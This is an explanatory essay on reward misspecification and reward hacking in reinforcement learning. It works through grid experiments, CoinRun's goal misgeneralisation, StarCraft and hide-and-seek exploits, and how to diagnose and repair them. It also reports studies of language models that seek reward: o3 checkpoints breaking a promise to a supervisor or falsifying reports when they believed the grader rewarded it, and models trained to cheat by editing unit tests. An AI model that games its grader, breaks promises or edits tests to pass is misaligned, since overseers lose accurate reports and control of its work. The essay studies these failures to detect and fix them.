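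The main tests use small grids where reaching the goal earns 10 points and entering a trap earns 4. Over 100 episodes on a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, an ordinary agent entered traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times, or 93.6 percent fewer. But Singha's agent had an average reward of only 1.23, which suggests that it seldom reached the goal. Singha attributes the low reward to avoiding the traps, but an agent that stayed at the start would avoid them too. Another table gives 141 and 10 visits for what looks like the same test. Three simulated annotators stood in for people.

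The formula also has a flaw when values are negative. An action with an estimated value of −10 and a divisor of 5 scores −2, so it ranks above an action whose value is known to be −3. Singha's guarantee that uncertainty lowers the score applies only to positive values.

More fundamentally, the method assumes that rewards are most wrong where the estimates or the judges disagree. It would leave the vacuum's reward for reversing unchanged, because that reward is exactly 90 and every estimate would agree on it after enough training. The evidence so far doesn't justify relying on the method as the main safeguard.

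### What restraint costs

All these methods limit behaviour that the designers did not foresee, including some good behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues' rule stops training as soon as any plausible true reward might start to fall, even if most others would keep rising. If the kitchen in the example were worth 2 and the bedroom 1, the cleaning robot could safely continue past the boundary and raise its true return from 1.8 to 2. Designers who knew only that the angle was at most 63 degrees would still have to stop it. In the experiments, stopping early lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

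Staying near a reference policy similarly limits the true reward an agent can reach. In the pandemic simulator, the best penalty on visits, which used the KL divergence, gave a true reward of −10.24, while an agent trained on the true reward reached −2.65. The best behaviour was too far from the reference policy for an agent to find it while staying close to that policy.

Sometimes no penalty weight prevents an exploit while still allowing improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in small grids: a safe one, one that exploits the visible reward, and one trained on the true reward. It tests whether any weight on a chi-squared penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward highest. In a task with rocks and diamonds, no weight did so in any of ten training runs. In a tomato-watering task, a suitable weight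 existed in none of the ten runs or in three, depending on how the agents chose their actions. Where no weight worked, any weight large enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvement, because both policies behaved very differently from the safe one.

Inverse Reward Design would make a robot avoid a harmless new carpet as strongly as it avoids lava, at least until someone gave it information about carpets. Human players would hardly ever have played AlphaGo's shoulder hit on the fifth line, so a strong enough penalty for departing from human play would have prevented that move too. Such a penalty would be a poor choice in Go, where the designers could measure winning exactly and a bad move could do no worse than lose a game. It may be a good choice for insulin dosing, where an exploit could put a patient in hospital before anyone noticed it.

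## Finding the cause of unexpected behaviour

The same unexpected behaviour in an agent can have different causes, and a repair that works for one may be useless for another. If the designers immediately change a number in the reward and the behaviour disappears, they may never find out why it appeared.

### Two scores for each behaviour

To find the cause of unexpected behaviour, the designers need a record of what the agent did and an example of what they wanted it to do in the same situation. They score both behaviours under the reward as written, then under the measure of true return.

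The designers should first switch exploration off and run several episodes, in case the unexpected behaviour was only a random action. They should also recalculate the reward from the recorded measurements and compare it with the reward that the training software logged. If the two differ, the agent has been learning from a different reward than the one the designers specified, and they should fix that bug before analysing the specified reward.

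| True return, compared with the intended behaviour | Reward, compared with the intended behaviour | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least as high | Higher or lower | A good solution that nobody expected |
| Lower | At least as high | A wrong reward, or a bug in the environment |
| Lower | Lower, even in the training environment | Incomplete learning |
| Lower | Lower, but only in new situations | A wrongly learned goal, or skills that don't transfer |

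For the vacuum with one bumper, careful driving has a true return of 70 and also earns 70 under the reward as written. Careless reversing has a true return of only 40 but earns 90 under the reward as written, so the reward is wrong. Careless forward driving scores 50 on both measures, so a vacuum that drives this way hasn't finished learning.

More training could still make the agent reverse carelessly, so before training it further, the designers should work out, or at least estimate, which behaviour earns the most reward.

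To tell a wrong reward from a bug in the environment, developers can ask whether the behaviour would still score well if the environment worked as intended. A simulated robot that surfs on boxes relies on unrealistic physics, but OpenAI's boat circled its lagoon without exploiting any bug, so the problem was its reward.

A solution that looks good needs checking too. If the measure of true return misses the same things as the reward, a bad behaviour will look like an unexpectedly good solution. For example, the robot hand that hovered in front of its object would have passed any test that relied on the same camera.

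### The pit

A small example shows how easily people can misdiagnose an agent. In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) describes a teaching tool in which an agent crosses a five-by-five grid from the top left corner to a goal in the bottom right. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the episode. Two squares are pits, which also end the episode and normally subtract 10 points. Every other step subtracts 0.1.

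The agent uses Q-learning and keeps a table of the return it estimates for each action in each square. In Jueng's experiments with edited rewards, it took the action with the highest estimate 70 percent of the time and otherwise chose at random.

Students can change the rewards, and Jueng suggests giving the pit a reward of +5. After 600 episodes of training, the agent went into a pit in all ten runs. With a pit reward of +20, it did so in all ten again. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, and it looks like reward hacking.

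The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps and the shortest route to a pit takes four. With the discount factor γ = 0.95 and a pit reward of P, the two returns are

goal: 10γ⁷ − 0.1(1 + γ + … + γ⁶) = 6.38

pit: Pγ³ − 0.1(1 + γ + γ²) = 0.857P − 0.285.

The best policy is to go to the goal when P is below 7.774 and to jump into the nearest pit when P is above it. At 7.774, the two policies are equally good.

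| Pit reward | Return from the pit | Return from the goal | Best policy | Runs that ended in a pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | 10 of 10 |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | 10 of 10 |

With a pit reward of +20, the agent has learned exactly what the reward favours, but at +5 it gets 4.00 when 6.38 was available. The pit is closer than the goal, so the agent tends to fall in early, and the reward raises its estimates for the squares leading to the pit. It then mostly heads for the pit, which ends the episode before it can explore as far as the goal. Jueng reports that 100 percent of the training episodes ended in a pit.

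The +5 agent needs to find the goal. The designers could start some episodes next to the goal, make the agent explore more, or add potential-based shaping that leads towards it. None of this would help at +20, because exploring the whole grid would only confirm that the pit gives the higher return. In that case, the designers have to lower the pit's reward below 7.774.

Jueng at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking, and now describes it as an exploration failure rather than a misspecified reward. The correction is right, but it makes the two kinds of failure look more separate than they are. With the pit at its usual −10, the same algorithm learned to reach the goal in the same number of episodes, so the +5 was part of the cause. The edited reward is also misspecified in the sense used so far. An agent that wanders forever without falling in has a return of −2, so falling into a pit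 scores higher than staying out of it, which is surely not what anyone wants. Both the reward and the agent's learning are flawed in the +5 case, and fixing either would probably get the agent to the goal.

The scores should use the same discount factor as training. Suppose the pit reward is 8.5. Without discounting, the goal is worth 9.3 and the pit 8.2, so a designer would conclude that an agent in the pit hadn't learned enough. With γ = 0.95, the pit is worth 7.00 and the goal 6.38, so the agent is doing what it was trained to do. Raising γ to 0.99 would make the goal worth more than the pit, 8.64 to 7.95, without changing the rewards.

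Jueng found the best policy with value iteration, which recalculates the value of every square from its neighbours until the values stop changing. This is easy with 25 squares but impossible for most real tasks. Designers of larger agents can instead use the written reward to score a hand-coded policy or a human attempt. If it scores higher than the agent, the agent has not found the best policy for that reward. A lower score shows only that the agent's behaviour earns more reward than that particular attempt, since an untried one may still beat the agent.

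Training the agent several times is a poor substitute. At +5 all ten runs agreed with one another, and all ten were wrong.

### AlphaGo's Move 37

AlphaGo surprised experts with a shoulder hit on the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol. One of its networks, which had learned from human games, put the chance of a human player choosing that move at about one in ten thousand.

The diagnosis was unusually easy because AlphaGo's reward and its true return were the same. Still, a single win is weak evidence about Move 37, since AlphaGo might have won without it. A fairer test would be to have AlphaGo play many games from the same position, half with Move 37 and half with the move a professional would have chosen, and compare the number of wins.

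AlphaGo also made moves late in some games that seemed to give points away. These looked like errors to people who judged positions by the size of the lead, but half a point is enough to win at Go, and a player who is ahead may be right to give up some points for safety. Designers should therefore decide what they mean by success before they look at surprising behaviour. Otherwise, they can too easily decide afterwards that a strange result was what they wanted, or condemn a good one because it looks odd.

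### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also fail with a correct reward and plenty of training. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues published an experiment with *CoinRun*, a platform game whose levels are generated by software. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

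The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent's skills still worked in the new levels, but it used them to pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

Suppose the coin is worth 10 points. On one of the new levels, an agent that collects it gets 10 and an agent that runs past it gets 0, and the true return is the same as the reward in both cases. We would also expect a score of 0 from an agent that hadn't finished learning, but the agent that ran past the coin did very well on its training levels and was still obviously competent on the new ones.

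A better reward on the same training levels would not have helped. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, a policy that goes to the coin and a policy that goes to the right-hand end make the same movements. Any reward calculated from what happens in the game, however carefully designed, therefore gives them the same return. A panel of experts who watched every run would also have to score them equally, so the levels contained no evidence about which policy the designers wanted.

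When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in as few as 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go and get it. This is surprising, because a policy that always ran to the end would miss the coin only in those levels, and so lose at most 2 percent of its return. Evidently that loss was enough to change what the agent learned.

In another of their environments, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were useful only for opening chests, but they were scarce during training, so picking up every one worked well. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent collected more than it could use.

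Designers can test what an agent has learned to pursue by separating things that always went together in training. For example, they could put the coin in the middle of one level, remove it from another, and add a wall halfway along a third. If the agent runs past the coin, the coin isn't its goal, but the agent could be heading for the end wall or just moving to the right. Each test can only rule out explanations that someone has thought of.

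### Whether the agent wants reward

The agent in *CoinRun* was rewarded for reaching a coin, but after millions of training steps it had not learned to pursue the coin. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, has argued that this should not surprise us, because trained agents do not generally optimise reward.

Turner argues that an agent doesn't necessarily want reward just because training maximises it. After an episode, the learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. If a robot gets reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish, go towards it and put it away. The robot doesn't need any idea of reward for this to work, and in many systems the policy never receives the reward as an input.

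The argument also applies to reward tampering. A robot that has never touched its reward code has never had that behaviour reinforced. It might be able to work out that changing the code would produce an enormous reward, but it has no reason to make the change unless it already cares about reward.

Some agents pursue reward by design. Jueng's agent looks up the action with the highest estimated return and takes it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analysed tampering using ideal agents that choose their plans by expected reward. Turner's claim is about deep reinforcement learning, where a large network can arrive at the same behaviour in many ways.

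The opposing argument is that training selects for whatever scores well, and an agent that works out what its grader rewards, then does it, should score well almost everywhere. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expect continued reinforcement learning to make language models more likely to discover this strategy, which they call reward-seeking. They define a model as a reward-seeker to the extent that it represents its grader and is guided by its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

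The variety of the training tasks may matter as much as their number. A habit that suits one kind of task is reinforced only on that kind, while thinking about the grader can increase reward on all of them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes this reward-seeking more likely to prevail, even if it is very rare at the start. When starting probability and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking prevails and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line. So if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, diversity has to increase by a roughly fixed factor to compensate. This result describes the toy model and shouldn't be used to forecast the behaviour of a particular language model.

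A genuine wish to do what the user wants is also useful on every task. If the grader is accurate, this wish should earn about as much reward as reward-seeking does, so the selection argument gives no reason to expect one over the other. The argument is strongest where the grader makes mistakes, because an agent that does whatever the grader rewards then scores higher than one that does the job properly. Every flaw in a reward therefore rewards a particular bad behaviour and also gives an advantage to agents that pay attention to the grader.

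Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds to the possible causes by describing reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally. According to the post, it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Turner denies that training an agent on reward necessarily makes it want reward, and the selection argument doesn't depend on that being true. It requires only that some agents start to think about their graders and earn more reward by doing so. The network that played *CoinRun* presumably had no concept of a grader for training to strengthen. A language model's training data includes a lot of text about how developers train language models, so the model is much more likely to start thinking about its grader.

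### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave the same as one whose goal is to satisfy its grader, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changed.

Stating a claim in the prompt does not work well, because a capable model may not believe it or may recognise that it is in a test. For example, GPT-5.5 treated one such conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way the users liked. Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the claim is true. The documents describe only what various parties reward or prefer, and never show a model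 acting on that information, since the model being trained might just copy the example.

Suppose the documents lead a model to believe that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python code, and the model starts to use them more. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support European law and started using comprehensions.

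Their solution was to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer explicit loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy.

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the users, and close to zero if it ignores both. For averages over several tasks, the comparison used log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of rates, because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. On this scale, a change from 1 to 5 percent is about ten times as large as one from 50 to 54 percent.

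The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that concentrated on capabilities and included no safety training. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which was a control that the researchers expected to matter little. They trained a separate copy of each checkpoint for every combination of the six pairs of parties, three matters of coding style and two directions, which made 36 copies per checkpoint. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

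On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party was on the other side. Gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This suggests that the model had not just become more responsive to documents about authority in general. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other sets of tasks.

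#### Promises

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then couldn't complete its programming task without it. Some copies learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

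| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports gave a similar result, with a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not create the dishonesty behind the 87 percent. They did change the result in the other column. When the model came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, it became honest most of the time, even though it had also learned that the company's leadership wanted the task completed. Developers can't rely on this effect, because they can't count on the model always believing the right thing about its grader.

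#### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had each trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, so they knew the right answer for each one. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

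They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the unit tests, the short programs that check whether code works. The average grader gap was 86 percentage points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 for the unmodified version, and 15 for the model based on Kimi K2.5, up from 2. These figures cover only comprehensions on short Python problems, but the averages over other tasks and styles mostly rose too.

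A model can cheat without being a reward-seeker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives the example of a model that habitually marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. The larger gap in the models trained to cheat suggests that they had learned something more general than a trick, because the documents never mentioned the tricks they had been trained on.

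In December 2026, vigji, a participant in a training course for AI safety researchers, attempted a replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear. This result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents were poor. Olmo's training may also have been too short or too different to produce the effect. For now, the evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from one training run at one company.

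Even a perfect measurement of this kind would only partly settle the disagreement with Turner. It would show that a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but not why. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified, and the method deliberately counts both as reward-seeking. Turner claimed that agents won't primarily value reward for its own sake, and a model that wants approval in order to avoid modification would not contradict that. The o3 results do count against a more comfortable conclusion people might draw from Turner, that a trained model won't care how it is graded.

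Anthropic has looked for similar signs in its models' internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads this activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which shows that the representation affects what the model does. However, a model can be aware of a grader without trying to satisfy it at the expense of what the developers want.

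A reward-seeker is hard to diagnose with this procedure. While it believes that an accurate grader is watching, its reward and its true return are both high, so the designers see no unexpected behaviour to investigate. As with the coin, they have to separate two things that have always gone together, here what they want and what the model thinks will score well.

### Why a trait spreads during training

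Measuring reward-seeking at several checkpoints shows whether it has increased, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it on several training pipelines and models. They hope such measurements will help people test the qualitative arguments that dominate the debate, such as Turner's and the selection argument.

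A simplified calculation, which is not the framework's own, shows what a training pressure might look like. Suppose a model mentions its grader in 10 percent of its attempts at a task. Those attempts earn 0.8 points on average and the others earn 0.6. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the share that mention the grader after one round is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.129,

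or about 13 percent. If the averages stayed the same, it would be about 66 percent after ten rounds.

Thinking about the grader might not be what causes the difference of 0.2 points. Perhaps the model mentions graders mostly when it reasons at length, and long reasoning leads to more correct answers. Mentions of the grader would then become more common along with long reasoning, without helping to earn the reward. To find out, the researchers would have to intervene, for example by removing the mentions from some attempts while leaving the rest of the reasoning unchanged, and see whether the reward fell.

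The distinction affects the repair. If mentioning the grader earns more reward because it helps the model exploit a flaw in the grader, fixing the flaw should remove the pressure. If the mentions spread only because they accompany good reasoning, fixing the grader will change nothing, and it may not need fixing. In either case, researchers can count the trait, such as a phrase, a shortcut or a broken promise. We can learn what training encouraged from why the trait became more common, but we still need experiments like those with the coin and the invented documents to find out what the model is trying to do.

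## Repairing the reward, the sensors or the environment

Once designers know why an agent misbehaves, they can change its reward, its sensors or its environment. Often any of these changes would stop the behaviour they have seen, so the choice depends mostly on what else each one would affect.

### Three ways to stop the vacuum reversing

The easiest repair for the vacuum is to subtract 0.5 points for every step in reverse. This needs no new sensor, because the software that drives the wheels already records their direction. Over 100 steps the penalty totals 50 points, which lowers the return for careless reversing from 90 to 40, the same as with a rear bumper connected to the reward. The designers could also remove the reverse gear, which counts as a change to the environment because the robot's body is part of it.

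A robot sometimes has a good reason to reverse. Suppose a careful robot spends ten of its 100 steps backing out of a corner at a speed of 0.3 and hits nothing. It earns 3 points for those ten steps and 63 points for the other 90.

| Repair | Careless reversing | Careful driving, with ten steps in reverse | Full speed with side scrapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 66 | 100 |
| Charge of 0.5 per reversing step | 40 | 61 | 100 |
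| Rear bumper | 40 | 66 | 100 |
| No reverse gear | Not possible | Not possible | 100 |

The penalty takes 5 points from a robot that has done nothing wrong, and the robot can avoid it by staying out of corners. Ten steps of ordinary careful driving earn 7 points, so a trip into a corner leaves the robot 4 points worse off without the penalty and 9 points worse off with it. The collisions might stop, but dust might build up in the corners.

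A smaller penalty would do less harm. Any penalty above 0.2 per step makes careless reversing score lower than careful driving, which earns 70 points. But if the robot later learned to reverse at full speed, it would earn 79 points under a penalty of 0.21, and reversing would be the better choice again. Under a penalty of 0.5 it would earn 50, still less than careful driving.

The penalty for reversing also gives the robot no reason to reverse carefully, since it is the same whether or not the robot backs into a table leg. A rear bumper connected to both the reward and the policy would discourage the collisions themselves. It seems the best of the three repairs if the robot often needs to reverse. If the robot can turn on the spot and never needs to back up, removing the reverse gear is simpler and leaves no way to exploit reversing.

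A change to the environment has to be in place wherever the agent will work. Removing the chairs from the test flat would also prevent collisions there, but the robot could still hit the chairs in its owner's home.

### The Lego robot that zigzagged backwards

A real robot had a problem very like the vacuum's. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran the learning algorithm Sarsa on board a small Lego robot. The robot was meant to follow a marked path and earned reward for staying on it. It could go forward, turn left or turn right. It had no action for reversing, so it apparently had to follow the path round its bends to keep earning reward.

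But the robot could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two of its actions, presumably the turns. It learned to drive along the straight first part of the path, back up and drive along it again, which let it avoid the bends.

The obvious repair was to base the reward on the robot's position, so that it would gain nothing by going back, but its sensors were too limited for that. The designers instead added a reward for the action of moving forward. Both this reward and the penalty for reversing depend on the robot's actions because the outcome is too hard to measure.

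Whether such a reward works depends on how twisty the path is. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each step on the path and 1 more for each forward step, and needs 40 steps of zigzagging to undo 10 steps forward. Each loop then earns 60 points in 50 steps, or 1.2 per step. A robot that follows the path and goes forward on half its steps earns more, at 1.5 per step. But on a path so twisty that the robot went forward on fewer than a fifth of its steps, looping would earn more. A reward for progress along the path would not have this problem.

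The designers might also have changed the path. If they had painted each stretch a different shade, a simple light sensor could perhaps have distinguished the stretches, and they could then have rewarded progress.

### Dirt under the rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tries to repair the reward in an environment built so that the sensor's fault is known exactly. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or cover dirt with a rug.

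The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares with no visible dirt. Covering or picking up a piece of dirt raises the count by 1. The true reward is 1 for each piece that reaches the bin.

Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-coded policies on 20 random layouts. One covered every piece of dirt it came to, and the other took dirt to the bin. The test showed that the sensor did not distinguish hiding dirt from cleaning it up. Its average final count was 24.0 for the first policy and 23.9 for the second, while their true rewards were 0 and 3.6.

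Osei then trained a neural network on changes in the sensor's count, with potential-based shaping to help it find the dirt. Training lasted 500 episodes of 40 steps, all on one layout, and the true reward stayed near zero. In the final test, the agent covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none.

#### The penalty

The repair subtracts 2 points each time the agent covers dirt, and another 2 if it is still carrying a piece when the episode ends. Without shaping or discounting, each piece of dirt is then worth 1 point if the agent delivers it, 0 if the agent leaves it alone, and −1 if the agent covers it or picks it up and never delivers it.

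Osei calls each of these bad events a cost of 1 and proves that, over a whole episode,

rise in the sensor's count = true reward + cost.

The proof goes through what can happen to a piece of dirt.

| What happens to the dirt | Rise in count | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
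| The agent leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the first number is the sum of the other two, so the totals must agree as well. Osei's proof uses only the first three cases and assumes that one of them applies to every piece. The trained agents left some dirt alone, but this fourth case adds zero to each total, so the totals still agree. The limit of one piece at a time matters because the software checks only whether the agent is carrying something at the end, not how much.

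Osei correctly stresses that the agent never trains on the true reward, but this is less impressive than it sounds. By the identity, anyone who can record the cost can subtract it from the rise in the count to get the true reward. With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, the total training reward would equal the true reward, apart from shaping and discounting. So the repair works by adding the information that the original sensor lacked.

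The penalty needs its own sensor to detect covering. That is easy in the grid, where covering is a separate action that the software can count. But a real robot might drag a rug over crumbs while driving past, and the designers would need a camera or something similar to detect this.

The new sensor also detects only the exploits the designers already know about. If a real robot pushed crumbs under the sofa, the count would rise by 1 with no true reward and no cost, and the identity would fail. A scale in the bin might be a better repair, because dirt hidden in any way would earn nothing. But it would make the reward sparser, and the designers would have to make sure the robot didn't put other things in the bin.

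#### The results

Osei trained the repaired agent for 800 episodes. The table, calculated from the reported totals, shows what each agent did with the four pieces of dirt in its final test.

| | Original reward | Penalty and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 2 | 0 |
| Delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Still carried at the end | 0 | 1 |
| Left alone | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in the sensor's count | 2 | 3 |

The repaired agent stopped covering dirt and put half of it in the bin. Osei also says that it no longer abandoned dirt, but its cost was 1 and it covered no dirt, so it must have been still carrying a piece when time ran out.

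The timing of the penalty may have contributed to this. The agent earns its point when it picks up the dirt, but the penalty comes only on the last step, and training used a discount factor of 0.95. If the agent picks up a piece at least 14 steps before the end and never delivers it, the discounted penalty is at most 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.98, less than the point it has already earned. The network's input also doesn't include the step number, so the agent can't tell when an episode is about to end. Rewarding the delivery instead of the pickup would avoid both problems.

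The original agent's figures are inconsistent. Of the 25 squares, four are dirty and one is the bin, so the sensor's count starts at 20. Covering two pieces of dirt should raise it to 22, but Osei reports a final count of 23. For the repaired agent, a rise of 3 does give the reported 23. The original agent's count may really have been 22, or the agent may also have picked up a third piece and never delivered it, in which case the rise and the cost should both be 3. The identity holds in both cases, as 2 = 0 + 2 or as 3 = 0 + 3, so Osei's check that it held for the trained agents can't show which is correct. Either way, the original agent had not finished learning to cheat, since covering all four pieces would have brought the count to 24.

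It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The repaired agent trained for longer, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstration episodes in which a hand-coded policy took dirt to the bin. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards the original agent's. This suggests that the penalty alone was not enough. The penalty can discourage covering, but the agent still has to discover the long sequence of actions that gets dirt into the bin.

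Osei did not test either agent on other layouts. Osei also proposes, but did not run, a stricter repair that limits the cost in each episode to K. The identity then guarantees that the true reward is at least the rise in the count minus K. Blocking the cover action after K uses would enforce part of this limit. Undelivered dirt is harder to block, because it counts as a cost only on the last step, when it is too late to act. A robot that did nothing would also satisfy the guarantee, since the count would not rise and the true reward could be zero.

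### Shields that grow back

Osei's grid has two known exploits. In a richer environment, fixing one exploit may just lead the agent to another, or may only partly correct the original fault.

Agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge learned to let enemy shields recover and then shoot them again. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) states that the goal is to win each battle as often as possible, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat. But the agents' reward was for damage. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the benchmark, the software divides the damage by the enemies' total health and shields, plus any bonuses, and multiplies the result by 20. Returns should therefore lie between 0 and 20, but they can be higher because health and shields regenerate.

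Suppose an enemy army has 200 points of health and 200 of shields, and there are no bonuses. Destroying it without giving it time to recover takes 400 points of damage and earns a reward of 20. If agents instead strip 150 points of shields, wait for them to recover, and do this four times, they deal 600 points of damage and earn 30, and they can still lose the battle when time runs out.

The designers could have switched regeneration off, but the battles would then have been less like *StarCraft II*. They could have rewarded only victories, but learning would have been slower. Or they could have deducted points for whatever the enemies recovered, much like deducting points when the bicycle agent rides away from its goal. Each cycle would then earn 150 points and lose 150. This seems the best of the three repairs, because it stops the agent from gaining points through any kind of regeneration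 without changing the game.

Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers patched the shield exploit, but don't say how. Some trouble with regeneration remained. When Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) produced *SMACv2*, the benchmark's successor, they had to fix a bug that could reward agents when enemies healed. This could happen if, for instance, the code rewarded the size of a change in the enemies' health whether it went up or down. With such a bug, an agent that had shot an enemy could earn more reward as the enemy healed, without shooting it again.

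#### Leaving the battlefield

The StarCraft agents also learned to leave the fighting to *StarCraft II*'s built-in AI, which was fairly good at it. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards were going up and the team thought training was going well. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the learning software controlled them, and the built-in AI then took over their units.

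The researchers changed the environment so that the built-in AI could no longer take control of the agents' units. This removed nothing useful, because there was no legitimate reason for the built-in AI to control them. The researchers could instead have penalised the agents for leaving the area, but then they would have had to choose a penalty large enough to outweigh the extra victories.

Dharna and colleagues say this happened after the shield exploit had been patched. Foerster's own account places it in the first experiments, before the researchers added shaping rewards, so it may have come earlier and is weak evidence that fixing one exploit exposes the next. It does show that the reward for damage was not the only problem. If the agents in those first experiments were rewarded only for winning, as Foerster's account suggests, their reward matched the stated goal and they still didn't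 learn to fight. The win rate would have gone up too, so a separate measure of true return based on victories would not have revealed the problem, which the researchers found by watching the agents.

Dharna and colleagues classify this case as an exploit of the environment, but add that they would have called it a reward exploit if the researchers had fixed it with a penalty. Because this classification depends on the repair, designers can't use it to choose one. Designers would do better to ask whether they can reliably detect the behavior and whether the agent ever has a good reason for it.

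### Hide-and-seek

The order of events is clearer in an experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Dharna and colleagues also describe. Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with blocks, ramps and movable walls, and the hiders had a head start. At first the world had no edges, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away from the seekers forever, holding the wall behind them to stay hidden.

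The researchers put walls around the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues presume the penalty was a precaution in case the agents got through the walls. The game then developed much as the researchers had hoped. The hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the hiders' walls.

Later the agents learned to exploit faults in the simulated physics. Seekers moved a box next to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the playing area at an angle that sent it through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it.

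That corner existed only because the researchers had added walls to stop the hiders running away. The walls were still worth adding, because there would have been no game without them, but they gave the agents new physics to exploit.

Box surfing also shows why it helps to repair the cause of a behaviour instead of penalising the behaviour. A penalty for standing on a moving box would stop the surfing, but agents might find another way to push themselves through the air. Letting agents push only when on the ground would rule out all such tricks but still allow them to climb on boxes, which is the sort of strategy the researchers wanted to see.

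### When patching comes to an end

Patching exploits one at a time must eventually work if two conditions hold. First, the agent can learn only a finite number of behaviours. Second, each repair moves the reward for at least one bad behaviour below that for the best good one, and never raises the reward for another bad behaviour above it. Each repair then shortens the list of exploits until none is left.

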